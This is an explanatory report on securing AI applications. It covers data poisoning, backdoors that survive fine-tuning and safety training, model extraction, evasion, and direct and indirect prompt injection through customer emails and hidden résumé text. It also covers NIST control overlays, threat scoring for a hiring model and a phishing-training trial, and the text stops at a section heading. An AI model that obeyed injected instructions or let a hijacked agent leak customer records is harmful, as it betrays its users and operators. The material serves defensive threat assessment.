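# Reducing the attack surface of AI applications through staff training and enterprise controls

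## What can be attacked in an AI application, and the four kinds of defence

An AI application is a product or internal system built on a trained model, together with its data, software, accounts and users. Its attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could put something into the system, take something out or change it. Organisations try to reduce that surface with controls, which are rules, processes or technical measures that lower a security risk. Much of this work is ordinary computer security. Some of it is new because a trained model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules written line by line, so someone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour.

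AI security was a concern before today's chatbots. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2019) put it on its list of ten strategic technology trends for the coming year. A longer write-up, Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), listed AI training data, training pipelines and machine-learning models as the things companies should secure. Gartner also forecast that through 2022, 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or manipulated inputs, but it did not explain how these attacks would be counted, so the forecast is of little use. The list of things to secure is still sound, but it is too short for an application that reads email and has credentials for other systems.

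### An insurer's email assistant

An imaginary insurance company wants help with the emails customers send about their claims. It collects several years of these emails and its staff's replies, along with public web pages about insurance. It downloads a language model that another organisation has trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on this collection, a step called fine-tuning. The result is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the model produces.

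Serving software loads the file. When an email arrives, the software adds the company's standing instructions and some relevant documents from a database, passes everything to the model as one long text, and shows the model's draft reply to a claims handler. The assistant also has accounts in the shared mailbox and the customer database, so it can look up a policy or send a reply. Such an account is called a non-human identity because a program uses it, not a person.

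Google's *Secure AI Framework*, a guide to protecting AI systems, covers four areas (data, infrastructure, model and application), and an attack on any of them could harm the insurer. What attackers can do depends on what they control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between control of the training data, control of the model itself, control of documents the model will read, and the ability only to send the model queries.

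The old emails and web pages are vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker places harmful examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Google counts changes to stored data as poisoning, as well as changes made before the data enters the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can make these earlier changes to web pages. Publishers of large datasets may distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker can buy some of those domains and put new content on them. It is even easier to get harmful examples into the insurer's data, because anyone who files a claim writes an email that may end up in next year's training data. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase.

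A downloaded model also exposes an organisation to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches the organisation by tampering with something it takes from a supplier, such as a dataset, a trained model or a software library. Fine-tuning does not reliably repair a tampered model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both the customer's own fine-tuning and extra safety training. Supply-chain attacks can also come through the processing components, which are the libraries, gateways, pipelines and databases that move data to and from the model.

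Anyone who can write to the model file can change what the assistant does, and anyone who can read it can steal a copy. Google considers an attack on the weights potentially as damaging as an attack on the code of traditional software. An attacker without either kind of access may still try model extraction, which means sending the model many queries and training another model on the answers to copy its abilities. (NIST defines the term more widely, as any attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters.) The copy will differ from the original but can perform about as well. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because the attacker can search the copy in private for inputs that fool it.

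Once the assistant is running, an attacker only has to send it something. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, often in ways a person would not notice. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an email worded to get past a spam filter. Real attempts can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

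Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. OWASP distinguishes it from evasion, which relies on misleading data rather than instructions. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text into a web page, document or email that the application will read for someone else, and the person harmed is often the user. An attacker could try this in any email to the insurer. The problem is worse for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Google describes telling the user's commands from untrusted content as a primary security challenge for agents.

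The damage from these attacks depends on what the assistant's connected accounts allow it to do. If the assistant can only write drafts, a successful injection produces a bad draft, which the claims handler may catch. If it can also search the whole customer database and send mail, the same injection can send customers' records to a stranger. An attacker who steals the assistant's access key can use that access directly, without having to fool the model.

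### Adversarial training of a model

Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where some methods can be proved secure under stated conditions. People therefore adopt most defences of models because they appear to work. Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than most defences. It trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often on such inputs.

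Christian Szegedy and others showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They tried training on such images, but each one took a lot of computation to produce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this training practical in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by finding a faster way to alter inputs. They computed whether raising or lowering each feature of an input, such as a pixel, would increase the model's error, then changed every feature by the same small amount in the direction that did. They trained the model on a mixture of unaltered and altered inputs, and kept generating new altered inputs against its current version.

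Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, of a type that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, x is an input, y is its correct answer, and f with the subscript θ is the model with parameters θ. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. E is the average over the data distribution D. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that keep this average low. In practice, a program alternates between the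 two. It attacks the current model on a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's answers on the attacked versions, and repeats.

A small example shows how this can change which model training produces. Suppose a fraud filter measures two features of an email, how unusual the sender's address is and how pushy the wording is, on scales where zero is average. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and a positive score means "fraudulent". One fraudulent email has values of 1 for the address and 0.2 for the wording. The loss for a fraudulent email is ln(1 + e^(−score)), the standard choice for this kind of model, so a high score means a low loss. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.4. The two candidate filters are one that relies mainly on wording, with weights 1 and 5, and one that uses only the address, with weights 1.5 and 0.

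| Filter | Score on the original email | Loss | Score after the worst allowed change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on wording | 2.0 | 0.13 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| Looks only at the address | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Ordinary training compares the losses on the original email and selects the filter that relies on wording. The attacker then lowers both features by 0.4, which reduces that filter's score by 0.4 × (1 + 5) = 2.4. The score falls below zero, so the email passes as genuine. The address-only filter's score falls by only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so it still catches the email. Adversarial training compares the losses after the attack, which are 0.91 for the wording filter and 0.34 for the address-only filter. It therefore selects the address-only filter, even though that filter does slightly worse on the original email. Goodfellow and colleagues' shortcut finds the exact worst case for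 a model this simple, but only approximates it for a deep network.

In an early test on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on altered inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such inputs. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so almost all of the benefit came from training on deliberately chosen alterations. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack that alters the image in many small steps. Under the strongest attacks they tested, their best networks correctly classified about 89% of handwritten digits and about 46% of small colour photographs.

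They also found that when the allowed changes were large, networks trained only against the one-step attack learned to resist that attack but not the many-step one. The formula also gives no guarantee outside S, and Vassilev and colleagues add that the method usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Language models bring further limits, as the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrates.

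### The same scheme with people in it

Adversarial training of staff similarly means exposing them to realistic simulated attacks and teaching them from the results. The best-known form is simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends its own staff fake phishing emails. The security team's search for a message that people will fall for is the inner maximisation. The lesson afterwards, perhaps a page that opens when someone clicks the link, is the outer minimisation, because it should make the employee less likely to fall for the next message. The set S is the tricks that the team is willing to use.

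The comparison holds only if the simulated attacks resemble real ones. A model trained on the wrong attack gained little, and an accountant who has practised only on badly spelled parcel notices might gain little too. Real attacks also change. In 2020, Gartner was already describing fraudulent emails that use machine learning to imitate a relative's writing style. Goodfellow's team made new attacks against each version of its model, and a security team could similarly rewrite its simulated emails as staff learn to spot the old ones.

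The learner also has to take in the lesson and apply it to new cases. A model's training program adjusts θ at every step, but an employee can close the page without learning anything. The average in the formula covers the whole distribution of inputs, including inputs that were not in the training data. For staff, this means recognising a different deception months later, on a busy afternoon. Experiments can test how far these assumptions hold, and researchers at UC San Diego Health ran a large one.

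### Four kinds of defence

Training models or people does not protect most of the insurer's attack surface. For example, it does not stop an attacker from using a stolen access key or tampering with a library. Organisations therefore combine several kinds of defence. The four that matter most for an application like this one are threat assessment, staff training, access control and monitoring.

A threat assessment is a structured list of what could be attacked, by whom, how, with what effect and which controls would counter it. One entry in the insurer's list might describe a fraudulent claimant who plants instructions in an email, with leaked customer records as the effect and tighter database permissions as the control. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* offers a starting point. It lists fifteen risks and shows where each enters a system, comes to light and can be countered. An assessment blocks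 no attack by itself, but it shows who is in a position to act, which is easy to get wrong. Google's *Controls*, a companion list of defences, makes whoever creates the model responsible for finding and removing poisoned training data. A company that merely buys an assistant cannot do this and has to ask its supplier. The insurer, which fine-tunes a downloaded model, can check its own emails but not the text that the original developer used.

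Staff training covers simulated phishing and lessons about AI systems, such as which documents an employee may paste into a chatbot. Google recommends security education for employees as a defence against every risk on its list, but its one-sentence recommendation doesn't specify what to teach or how.

Access control restricts who and what may reach data, models and connected systems. Its main principle is least privilege, which gives each person, program or AI agent only the access needed for its task. Google wants an agent's permissions to vary with the request, and wants users to approve any action that alters their data. The insurer's assistant could then open only the policy that an email concerns. A hostile email might still take over the assistant, but the attacker could reach only one customer's record.

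Monitoring means watching the training data, the model and the processing components for signs of tampering or misuse. It includes keeping provenance, a verifiable record of where data, a model or software came from and what has been done to it. It also includes logging while the application runs. OWASP recommends recording which documents the software gave the model for each request, so that an investigator can trace an injection to the document that contained it and to whoever put it there. Limits on the number of queries slow down extraction and the search for evasive inputs, although an attacker can avoid them by preparing the inputs on a similar model elsewhere. Alarms also need a person or an automated system to act on them. Because a hijacked agent may keep working while people investigate, OWASP advises operators to be able to revoke its credentials and isolate its session without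 relying on the agent itself. Automatic blocks that are too strict, however, also stop legitimate customers.

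## Assessing AI-specific threats: NIST's example of a résumé-screening system

In January 2026 NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of a guide to securing predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify things instead of writing text. One of its two examples is a hiring system. A model scans résumés, predicts how well each candidate would do and carries out the first round of screening, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires, whether or not they went well. (The other example predicts when machinery will need repair.)

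NIST describes the hiring system in a few lines and lists controls that might protect it, but the outline contains no worked threat assessment, so an employer would have to supply the data flows, attackers and scores itself. Strangers write all of the model's input and, because the model is updated, some of its later training data.

### How NIST builds an overlay

The guide will be an overlay, which adapts a standard list of controls to one technology or one kind of organisation. NIST keeps a catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which US federal agencies generally follow. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three standard lists of security controls from the catalogue, called baselines, for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An overlay can add controls to a baseline, fill in blanks such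 as how often to scan for flaws, or explain how an existing control applies to something new.

Each control has a code. AC-06 is the sixth control in the access control family, and a number in brackets, as in SA-11(02), marks an enhancement to the basic control.

To build the overlay, NIST takes the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' classification and looks for controls in the catalogue that would counter them. It then works out which of these an organisation should already have, assuming that the AI system belongs in the moderate category and that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place. Finally, it tailors the controls to the example systems. Because the overlay assumes the baseline is in place, a small firm unfamiliar with SP 800-53 could adopt the whole overlay and still lack basic protections. NIST has asked reviewers whether to keep this assumption.

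The outline has full entries for eleven controls and enhancements, five of which are already in the moderate baseline, and names another 48 as candidates. NIST did not change the requirements in the eleven entries. It added explanations and, for one control, proposed when to act. So far, the overlay mostly explains how to apply ordinary security to a model. This is useful because an auditor who knows what least privilege means for a payroll database may not know what it means for a training pipeline.

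### Where the data goes and who can touch it

An imaginary bus company receives 20,000 applications a year, interviews 1,000 people and hires 250. An applicant uploads a résumé to the careers site, and a program called a parser extracts the text. A text encoder, a model the company downloaded, turns the text into a list of numbers. A small classifier that the company trained itself turns those numbers into a score. Recruiters invite the highest scorers to an interview and record the results in the personnel system. Every three months, a training pipeline collects the résumés and results, retrains the classifier and replaces the old version.

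| Asset | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming résumés | Any applicant | Recruiters, the parser, the scoring service |
| Interview and hiring results | Interviewers, recruiters, administrators of the personnel system | The same people and the training pipeline |
| Training data | Data scientists, the training pipeline | Data scientists, the training pipeline |
| Text encoder and software libraries | Their outside developers, the engineers who install updates | Anyone, since they are public |
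| Classifier file | Data scientists, the training pipeline | Data scientists, the scoring service |
| Scores | The scoring service | Recruiters, a monitoring program |

Interview results are the easiest of these to overlook. Recruiters enter them routinely, and probably nobody has told them that the results become training data. The results supply the labels, which are the correct answers from which the classifier learns. Applicants control the examples they submit, but interviewers control how those examples are labeled.

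If the company rented the whole service from a cloud supplier, the supplier's staff would appear in nearly every row, and the company would have to ask the supplier about any access it could not see itself.

### Which attacks fit this system

Applicants have always tailored their résumés, so the company first has to decide what counts as an attack. Describing real experience in the words of the job advertisement is ordinary self-promotion, but adding white text on a white page, which the parser reads and a recruiter never sees, is evasion.

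Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier whose workings the attacker cannot see, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An applicant to the bus company gets one yes or no per application. At one application a fortnight, 1,000 queries would take 38 years, although someone using many false names could go faster. It is quicker to practise on a similar model. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email filter by training such a shadow model and using what they learned from it. If many employers rent the same screening product, applicants may not need a shadow model, because they can compare their results with each other.

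The quarterly updates help the company defend against such tricks. When an applicant tricks the model and then fails the interview, their résumé becomes a training example with the correct label. Adversarial training deliberately does roughly the same thing. The updates only help if interviewers catch these applicants and enough of them use the same trick.

The updates also expose the system to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and all the real cases they describe involve models that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Another case comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by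 the US non-profit MITRE. Someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make the service misclassify that family.

The bus company's exposure depends partly on which applicants its data scientists include in the training data, a choice they might not think of as a security matter. If they train only on people the company has interviewed, an outsider who wanted to plant twenty examples among the year's thousand would have to get twenty accomplices interviewed, and the interviewers would still decide whether each one counts as a success. If they also count everyone the model screened out as a failure, an outsider could add two hundred failures by submitting two hundred bogus applications that the model rejects, and nobody at the company would have met any of the applicants. If all of those applications named the same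 college, the model might learn to give that college's real graduates lower scores.

Excluding screened-out applications from the training data prevents this, but then the data contains no evidence about good candidates the model has rejected. To get that evidence, the company could interview a random fifty of the 19,000 people it rejects each year. Each bogus application would have about a 0.26% chance of selection, so two hundred of them would lead to about half an interview on average.

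Whether the company would notice a successful poisoning attack depends partly on how many results it changes. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in its accuracy figures, while targeted poisoning, which changes the results for only a few cases, is notoriously hard to defend against. They also cite an impossibility result on poisoning aimed at a subgroup. Hiring data contains many subgroups, such as the graduates of one college or the former staff of one rival.

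The text encoder could come with a backdoor, or a library could contain malicious code. Another threat is membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for an unusually small error on that record as a sign that it was, because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. For a hiring model, this would reveal that the person had applied for a job, which might interest their current employer. However, the attacker would need access to the scores, which applicants don't have.

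NIST's draft mapping covers these attacks unevenly. In its eleven full entries, NIST never cites the classification's numbers for backdoor poisoning, black-box evasion (by an attacker who cannot see inside the model) or clean-label poisoning (by an attacker who cannot choose the labels). In the entry on denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working), it cites the number for model extraction. NIST warns that the list is incomplete, but the hiring example needs the missing classes because an applicant can neither see inside the model nor choose the labels.

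### Scoring six threats

A common way to rank threats is to multiply each one's likelihood by its impact. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* lists factors for judging likelihood, including motive, access, the skill and money required, the number of potential attackers and the risk of getting caught. By these measures, evasion is close to certain at the bus company, because twenty thousand people a year want a high score, they all have access, and most risk nothing worse than a rejection they might have received anyway.

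Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. Job applicants also have a financial motive to fool a résumé-screening system.

The scores below run from 1 to 5 and are illustrative. A real company would argue over every one of them.

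| Threat | Attack class | Likelihood × impact (illustrative) | Main controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a program's stolen access key to copy résumés | Ordinary intrusion | 3 × 5 = 15 | AC-06 | Whatever that program needs to read |
| An applicant manipulates a résumé to get a high score | Evasion | 5 × 2 = 10 | SI-10, SI-04(02), the interview itself | Wasted interviews, and honest applicants who lose a place |
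| The text encoder or a library contains something malicious | Supply-chain model poisoning | 2 × 5 = 10 | SR-04, RA-05, SA-11(02) | Tampering that the supplier has not noticed |
| An interviewer records false results | Targeted poisoning | 2 × 4 = 8 | AC-06, SR-04, review of logs | Small, plausible lies |
| Someone submits bogus applications in bulk to distort the next update | Data poisoning | 2 × 3 = 6 | SI-10, training only on interviewed applicants | The few that reach an interview |
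| Someone with access to the scores works out who has applied | Membership inference | 1 × 4 = 4 | AC-06, noise added during training | Guesses from the scores that recruiters must see |

The threat with the highest score is the most conventional one. It has no number in Vassilev and colleagues' classification because they leave conventional intrusions to general security guides. A team that worked only from a list of attacks on machine learning would have missed it. NIST relies on the moderate baseline to address this threat, which is another reason to check that the baseline has actually been implemented.

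Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give very different threats the same score. Résumé tricks and a malicious encoder both score 10, but the first is a constant nuisance and the second a rare disaster. A company that could not survive the disaster should deal with the encoder first, even though the scores are equal. The impact scores also omit harm to people outside the company. If forty applicants a year trick their way into an interview, the company loses forty interview slots, which it can tolerate, but forty honest applicants lose their chance. OWASP's definition of risk includes harm to others, so the assessment should count those forty people.

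### What the controls would do

AC-06, least privilege, helps against three of the six threats. NIST suggests giving the training pipeline, the scoring service and the monitoring program separate, unshared identities, each with access only to particular datasets, model files and computers. At the bus company, the scoring service could then read the classifier but not replace it, and someone who stole its key could not rewrite the interview results. NIST also expects permissions to change over a system's life, so someone has to withdraw those no longer needed. Companies often fail to do this, as the 2025 theft of access tokens from the chat product Drift showed.

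SI-10, input validation, means checking that a system's inputs are of the kind it was designed to accept. So far NIST has only listed it by name, along with an enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A careers site cannot restrict its sources, because it has to accept résumés from strangers. It can restrict formats and file sizes, and it can compare the text the parser extracted with the text a person would see on the page. That comparison catches white-on-white text but not well-written false claims.

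SI-04(02) calls for automated monitoring in real time. NIST says the tools should track all activity around the data and the model, identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, and flag unusual patterns that could mean someone is extracting information. There is good reason to doubt that this control can do all of that. Vassilev and colleagues, whose report is NIST's source for the attacks, write that Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. They also cite later work which found that detecting such examples is as hard as building a model that resists them. The bus company would do better to watch for cruder signs, such as three hundred applications from one internet address, or a drop in the average score of a college's graduates after an update.

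SR-04, the provenance control, requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain the history of chosen systems, components and associated data, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-4 Provenance*. That history may include the people who made changes. NIST lists this control by name only as well. For each version of the classifier, the company could record which résumés and interview results went into it, who entered those results, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the text encoder, which would change if anyone altered the file. If the company later found that an interviewer had lied, it could remove the affected records and retrain. Without this history, it would have to guess how far back the damage went. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique, poison forensics, which traces an attack on the running model back to the training examples that caused it.

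RA-05 is vulnerability scanning. NIST proposes scans when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It notes that existing tools may need adapting to model files and to machine-learning libraries, which change often. Scanners mostly look for known software flaws, so they could find an outdated library in the training pipeline but would not recognise a false interview result.

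Under SA-11(02), developers do threat modelling, the kind of exercise the bus company has just been through, and keep it up to date as they learn more. The control is not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds to the baseline here. NIST expects the same methods whether the company builds the model or buys it, which gives a buyer grounds to ask the supplier for its threat model. NIST assigns this control to training and deployment but not to maintenance, which looks like a mistake because the interview results come in during maintenance. Perhaps NIST counts retraining as training. If so, the final version should make that clear.

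### What remains, and when to assess again

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The company can reduce it further, pay someone else to take it on, stop the risky activity or accept it. OWASP AI Exchange considers a system secure enough when the organisation has dealt with every identified risk in one of these ways. At the bus company, a manager might reasonably accept the risk of some résumé tricks because a person interviews every candidate before the company hires anyone. The manager should be more careful about accepting the risk from the encoder, since the company cannot inspect how the encoder's developers trained it.

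The decision to accept a risk depends on current circumstances. If the company let the model make job offers without an interview, evasion would go from a nuisance to its largest problem, and the company would also lose the interviews that now correct the training data. That change should trigger a new assessment, as should a new text encoder, a move to a supplier's cloud, a different definition of a "successful" hire, or an incident at another employer that uses the same software.

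A routine quarterly update hardly justifies repeating the whole assessment, but it still needs a check. Under CM-04, NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias. It also expects organisations to hold back a model that doesn't meet their own quality measures, under SA-15(01). The company could keep a fixed set of résumés that are never used for training, score them with the old and new classifiers, and have someone investigate any large differences before the new classifier goes live.

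### The same system under two other methods

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), written for MITRE when NIST had published no guidance on securing AI systems, sets out a method for assessing threats to them. It divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. For each threat, an assessor asks which controls address it in each element, and at least one element must have such a control. The threats draw on ATLAS, which covers attacks from early reconnaissance to their effects, and the controls come from SP 800-53. Federal assessors can therefore add the method to their usual process. The framework also supplies interview questions.

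SAFE-AI raises a problem for the bus company that is missing from the table of threats. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must assume that the information is now part of the model and protect the model accordingly. The classifier changes every three months after exposure to thousands of résumés. Suppose an engineer copies it to a test server so that a contractor can try out a new library. Personal data may have moved to a machine with weaker protection, even though nobody has attacked the system. Copying a trained model to a test machine can feel as harmless as the normal practice of moving code from test machines to live ones. Kressel and colleagues want assessors to consider accidents like this as well as attacks.

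OWASP determines which threats apply to a system by asking who trains the model, who runs it, whether its output can trigger actions, and whether the training data is sensitive. The bus company trains its own classifier on sensitive data, so poisoning and data leaks are relevant threats. A company whose training data was public could rule out attacks that reconstruct that data. OWASP's guide mentions many cases of organisations defending against threats that effectively did not matter to them. OWASP also asks who would gain from an attack. A patient usually has no reason to fool a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph, but a job applicant has an obvious reason to fool a hiring model.

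The question about generative AI is especially useful here. If the bus company added a language model to summarise résumés for recruiters, a sentence hidden in a résumé could work as an indirect prompt injection. OWASP uses a résumé inserted into a prompt as its example of this attack. NIST plans a separate overlay for generative AI and says organisations can use several overlays together, but a team that classed its system as predictive two years ago might never consult the new one. The team would catch the change if it asked OWASP's questions again.

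NIST's outline is the most precise about controls. An auditor can check a system against an entry such as AC-06, and the 48 candidates include privacy controls on consent and the purposes for which an organisation uses personal data. SAFE-AI is better for tracing where sensitive information travels, and OWASP is better for deciding which threats are worth addressing. The bus company could start with OWASP's questions, because they take the least time and shorten the list, and then use NIST's entries to specify the controls.

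None of the three would show whether the company's model discriminates. Kressel and colleagues put fairness outside their scope. OWASP's questions cover manipulation by attackers, and OWASP leaves other sources of bias to other specialists. NIST mentions bias as a possible effect of configuration changes. An employer could fix every weakness in the table and still run a model that gives women lower scores because past interviewers did, so it needs a separate assessment for discrimination.

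### Whether assessments reduce incidents

A company that has thought about false interview results is probably better placed to prevent them, but NIST's outline contains no figures on whether organisations that use overlays suffer fewer incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a sister project of the AI Exchange, has begun to use incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, said that for the 2026 edition the project had tested experts' views against thousands of real incidents. That should improve the ranking of risks, but it cannot show whether organisations that work through the list have fewer incidents.

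Such a comparison would be hard to do well. Organisations that assess their systems tend to have more money and larger security teams, so they might do better anyway. They might also look worse, because they keep logs and notice incidents that others miss. A researcher could avoid both problems by helping a random half of a group of similar firms to assess their systems, then testing all the firms with the same simulated attacks. Until someone does that, the case for threat assessment rests on reasoning and on individual findings, such as the finding that a careless choice of training data would have exposed a college's graduates.

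### Unfinished overlays and a postponed law

The overlays were still unfinished in late 2026. In January, NIST planned to publish the predictive AI volume as a draft for public comment by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Volumes on generative AI, AI agents and AI developers are due to follow. The overlays will be optional, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

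That day, NIST also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The related Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile. The new names follow an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change earlier documents, so anyone searching for this material needs both names. The technology is the same under the new terms. For example, NIST's page now uses "predictive SI" for a small classifier that sorts job applications.

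In the European Union, the bus company would also have legal duties. The AI Act treats systems that filter job applications as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which covers most of the table above. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, as could happen if the bus company's model learned from its own rejections.

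These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as this one and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). European standards bodies are working out what compliance will involve. OWASP AI Exchange says it has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft standard for the Act, so a company that works through OWASP's questions now may find some of the later requirements familiar.

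### The missing training controls

SP 800-53 has a family of controls for staff awareness and training, the AT family. NIST's outline includes none of them among its eleven full entries or 48 candidates. This is odd for a hiring system, in which recruiters routinely open files from strangers and also enter the labels.

The assumed moderate baseline partly fills this gap by requiring staff training. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System Awareness and Training Standard* (2023) lists the training controls that apply at each level of impact. At the moderate level, all staff must learn to deal with social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and employees with particular roles must be trained for them. But the baseline was not written for AI, and without tailoring from NIST, nothing in it would lead the company to tell interviewers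 that their entries will train a model.

Practical exercises are the other omission. The catalogue contains an enhancement for them, AT-02(01). It calls for exercises that "simulate events and incidents", according to *Awareness and Training*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Simulated phishing would fit that description. However, Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists social-engineering training in the moderate and high baselines but practical exercises in none. The bus company could therefore meet every assumption behind NIST's overlay without sending its recruiters a simulated phishing email.

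## Teaching staff with simulated attacks: the UC San Diego Health trial

If the bus company's recruiters never receive a simulated phishing email, what they miss depends on how much these emails teach. Many organisations assume they teach a lot. The US health department recommends monthly simulations for medium-sized and large healthcare organisations, and selling them is a multi-billion-dollar industry. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, ran a randomised trial on its full-time staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

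### How the trial worked

The trial ran from January to October 2023 and covered 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance and IT staff. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, about one a month. The security team used ten different emails, each with its own lure, the story meant to make the reader click. The lures included a change to the vacation policy, a traffic ticket and a suspended Outlook account. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

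The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of up to 3,950 people, which determined the page they saw after a click. One group saw a static page of general tips. Another saw a static page showing the email they had fallen for, with the warning signs highlighted. Two groups had to answer questions, one about a standard example and the other about the email they had fallen for. The control group saw an ordinary "404" error page that didn't mention phishing. Each group also contained four random subgroups that received the emails in different orders, so every email reached both trained and untrained people.

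Researchers call this embedded training, because the lesson comes at the moment of the mistake. All employees also had to take an annual online security course.

Microsoft's mail system sometimes followed the links in test emails automatically to check them, so Ho and colleagues removed clicks that came from Microsoft's own networks. They also dropped two months of data from parts of the untrained group because the mail system had quarantined nearly all of the test emails. A company's raw click counts may therefore partly reflect its security software as well as its employees' behavior.

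### What the lessons changed

The choice of lure affected the click rate far more than any lesson did. The rate ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook email to 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. Across all ten emails, the trained groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points below the untrained group's. The table shows six of the ten emails, with a simple average of the four trained groups' click rates for each.

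| Lure | Untrained group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The benefit is small but probably real. Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%), after adjusting for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier clicks. Training prevented about 17 clicks for every 1,000 emails, a drop of about 1.7 percentage points. UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, described the effect as a 2% lower likelihood of clicking, which confuses percentage points with percentages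 and understates the benefit.

The annual course had no measurable effect. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the hospital required everyone to take the course, so there was no group without it. Comparing recent and less recent graduates would not have revealed a benefit that never faded.

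The hospital also could not have solved the problem by finding a few careless people. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

### Why so few people learned anything

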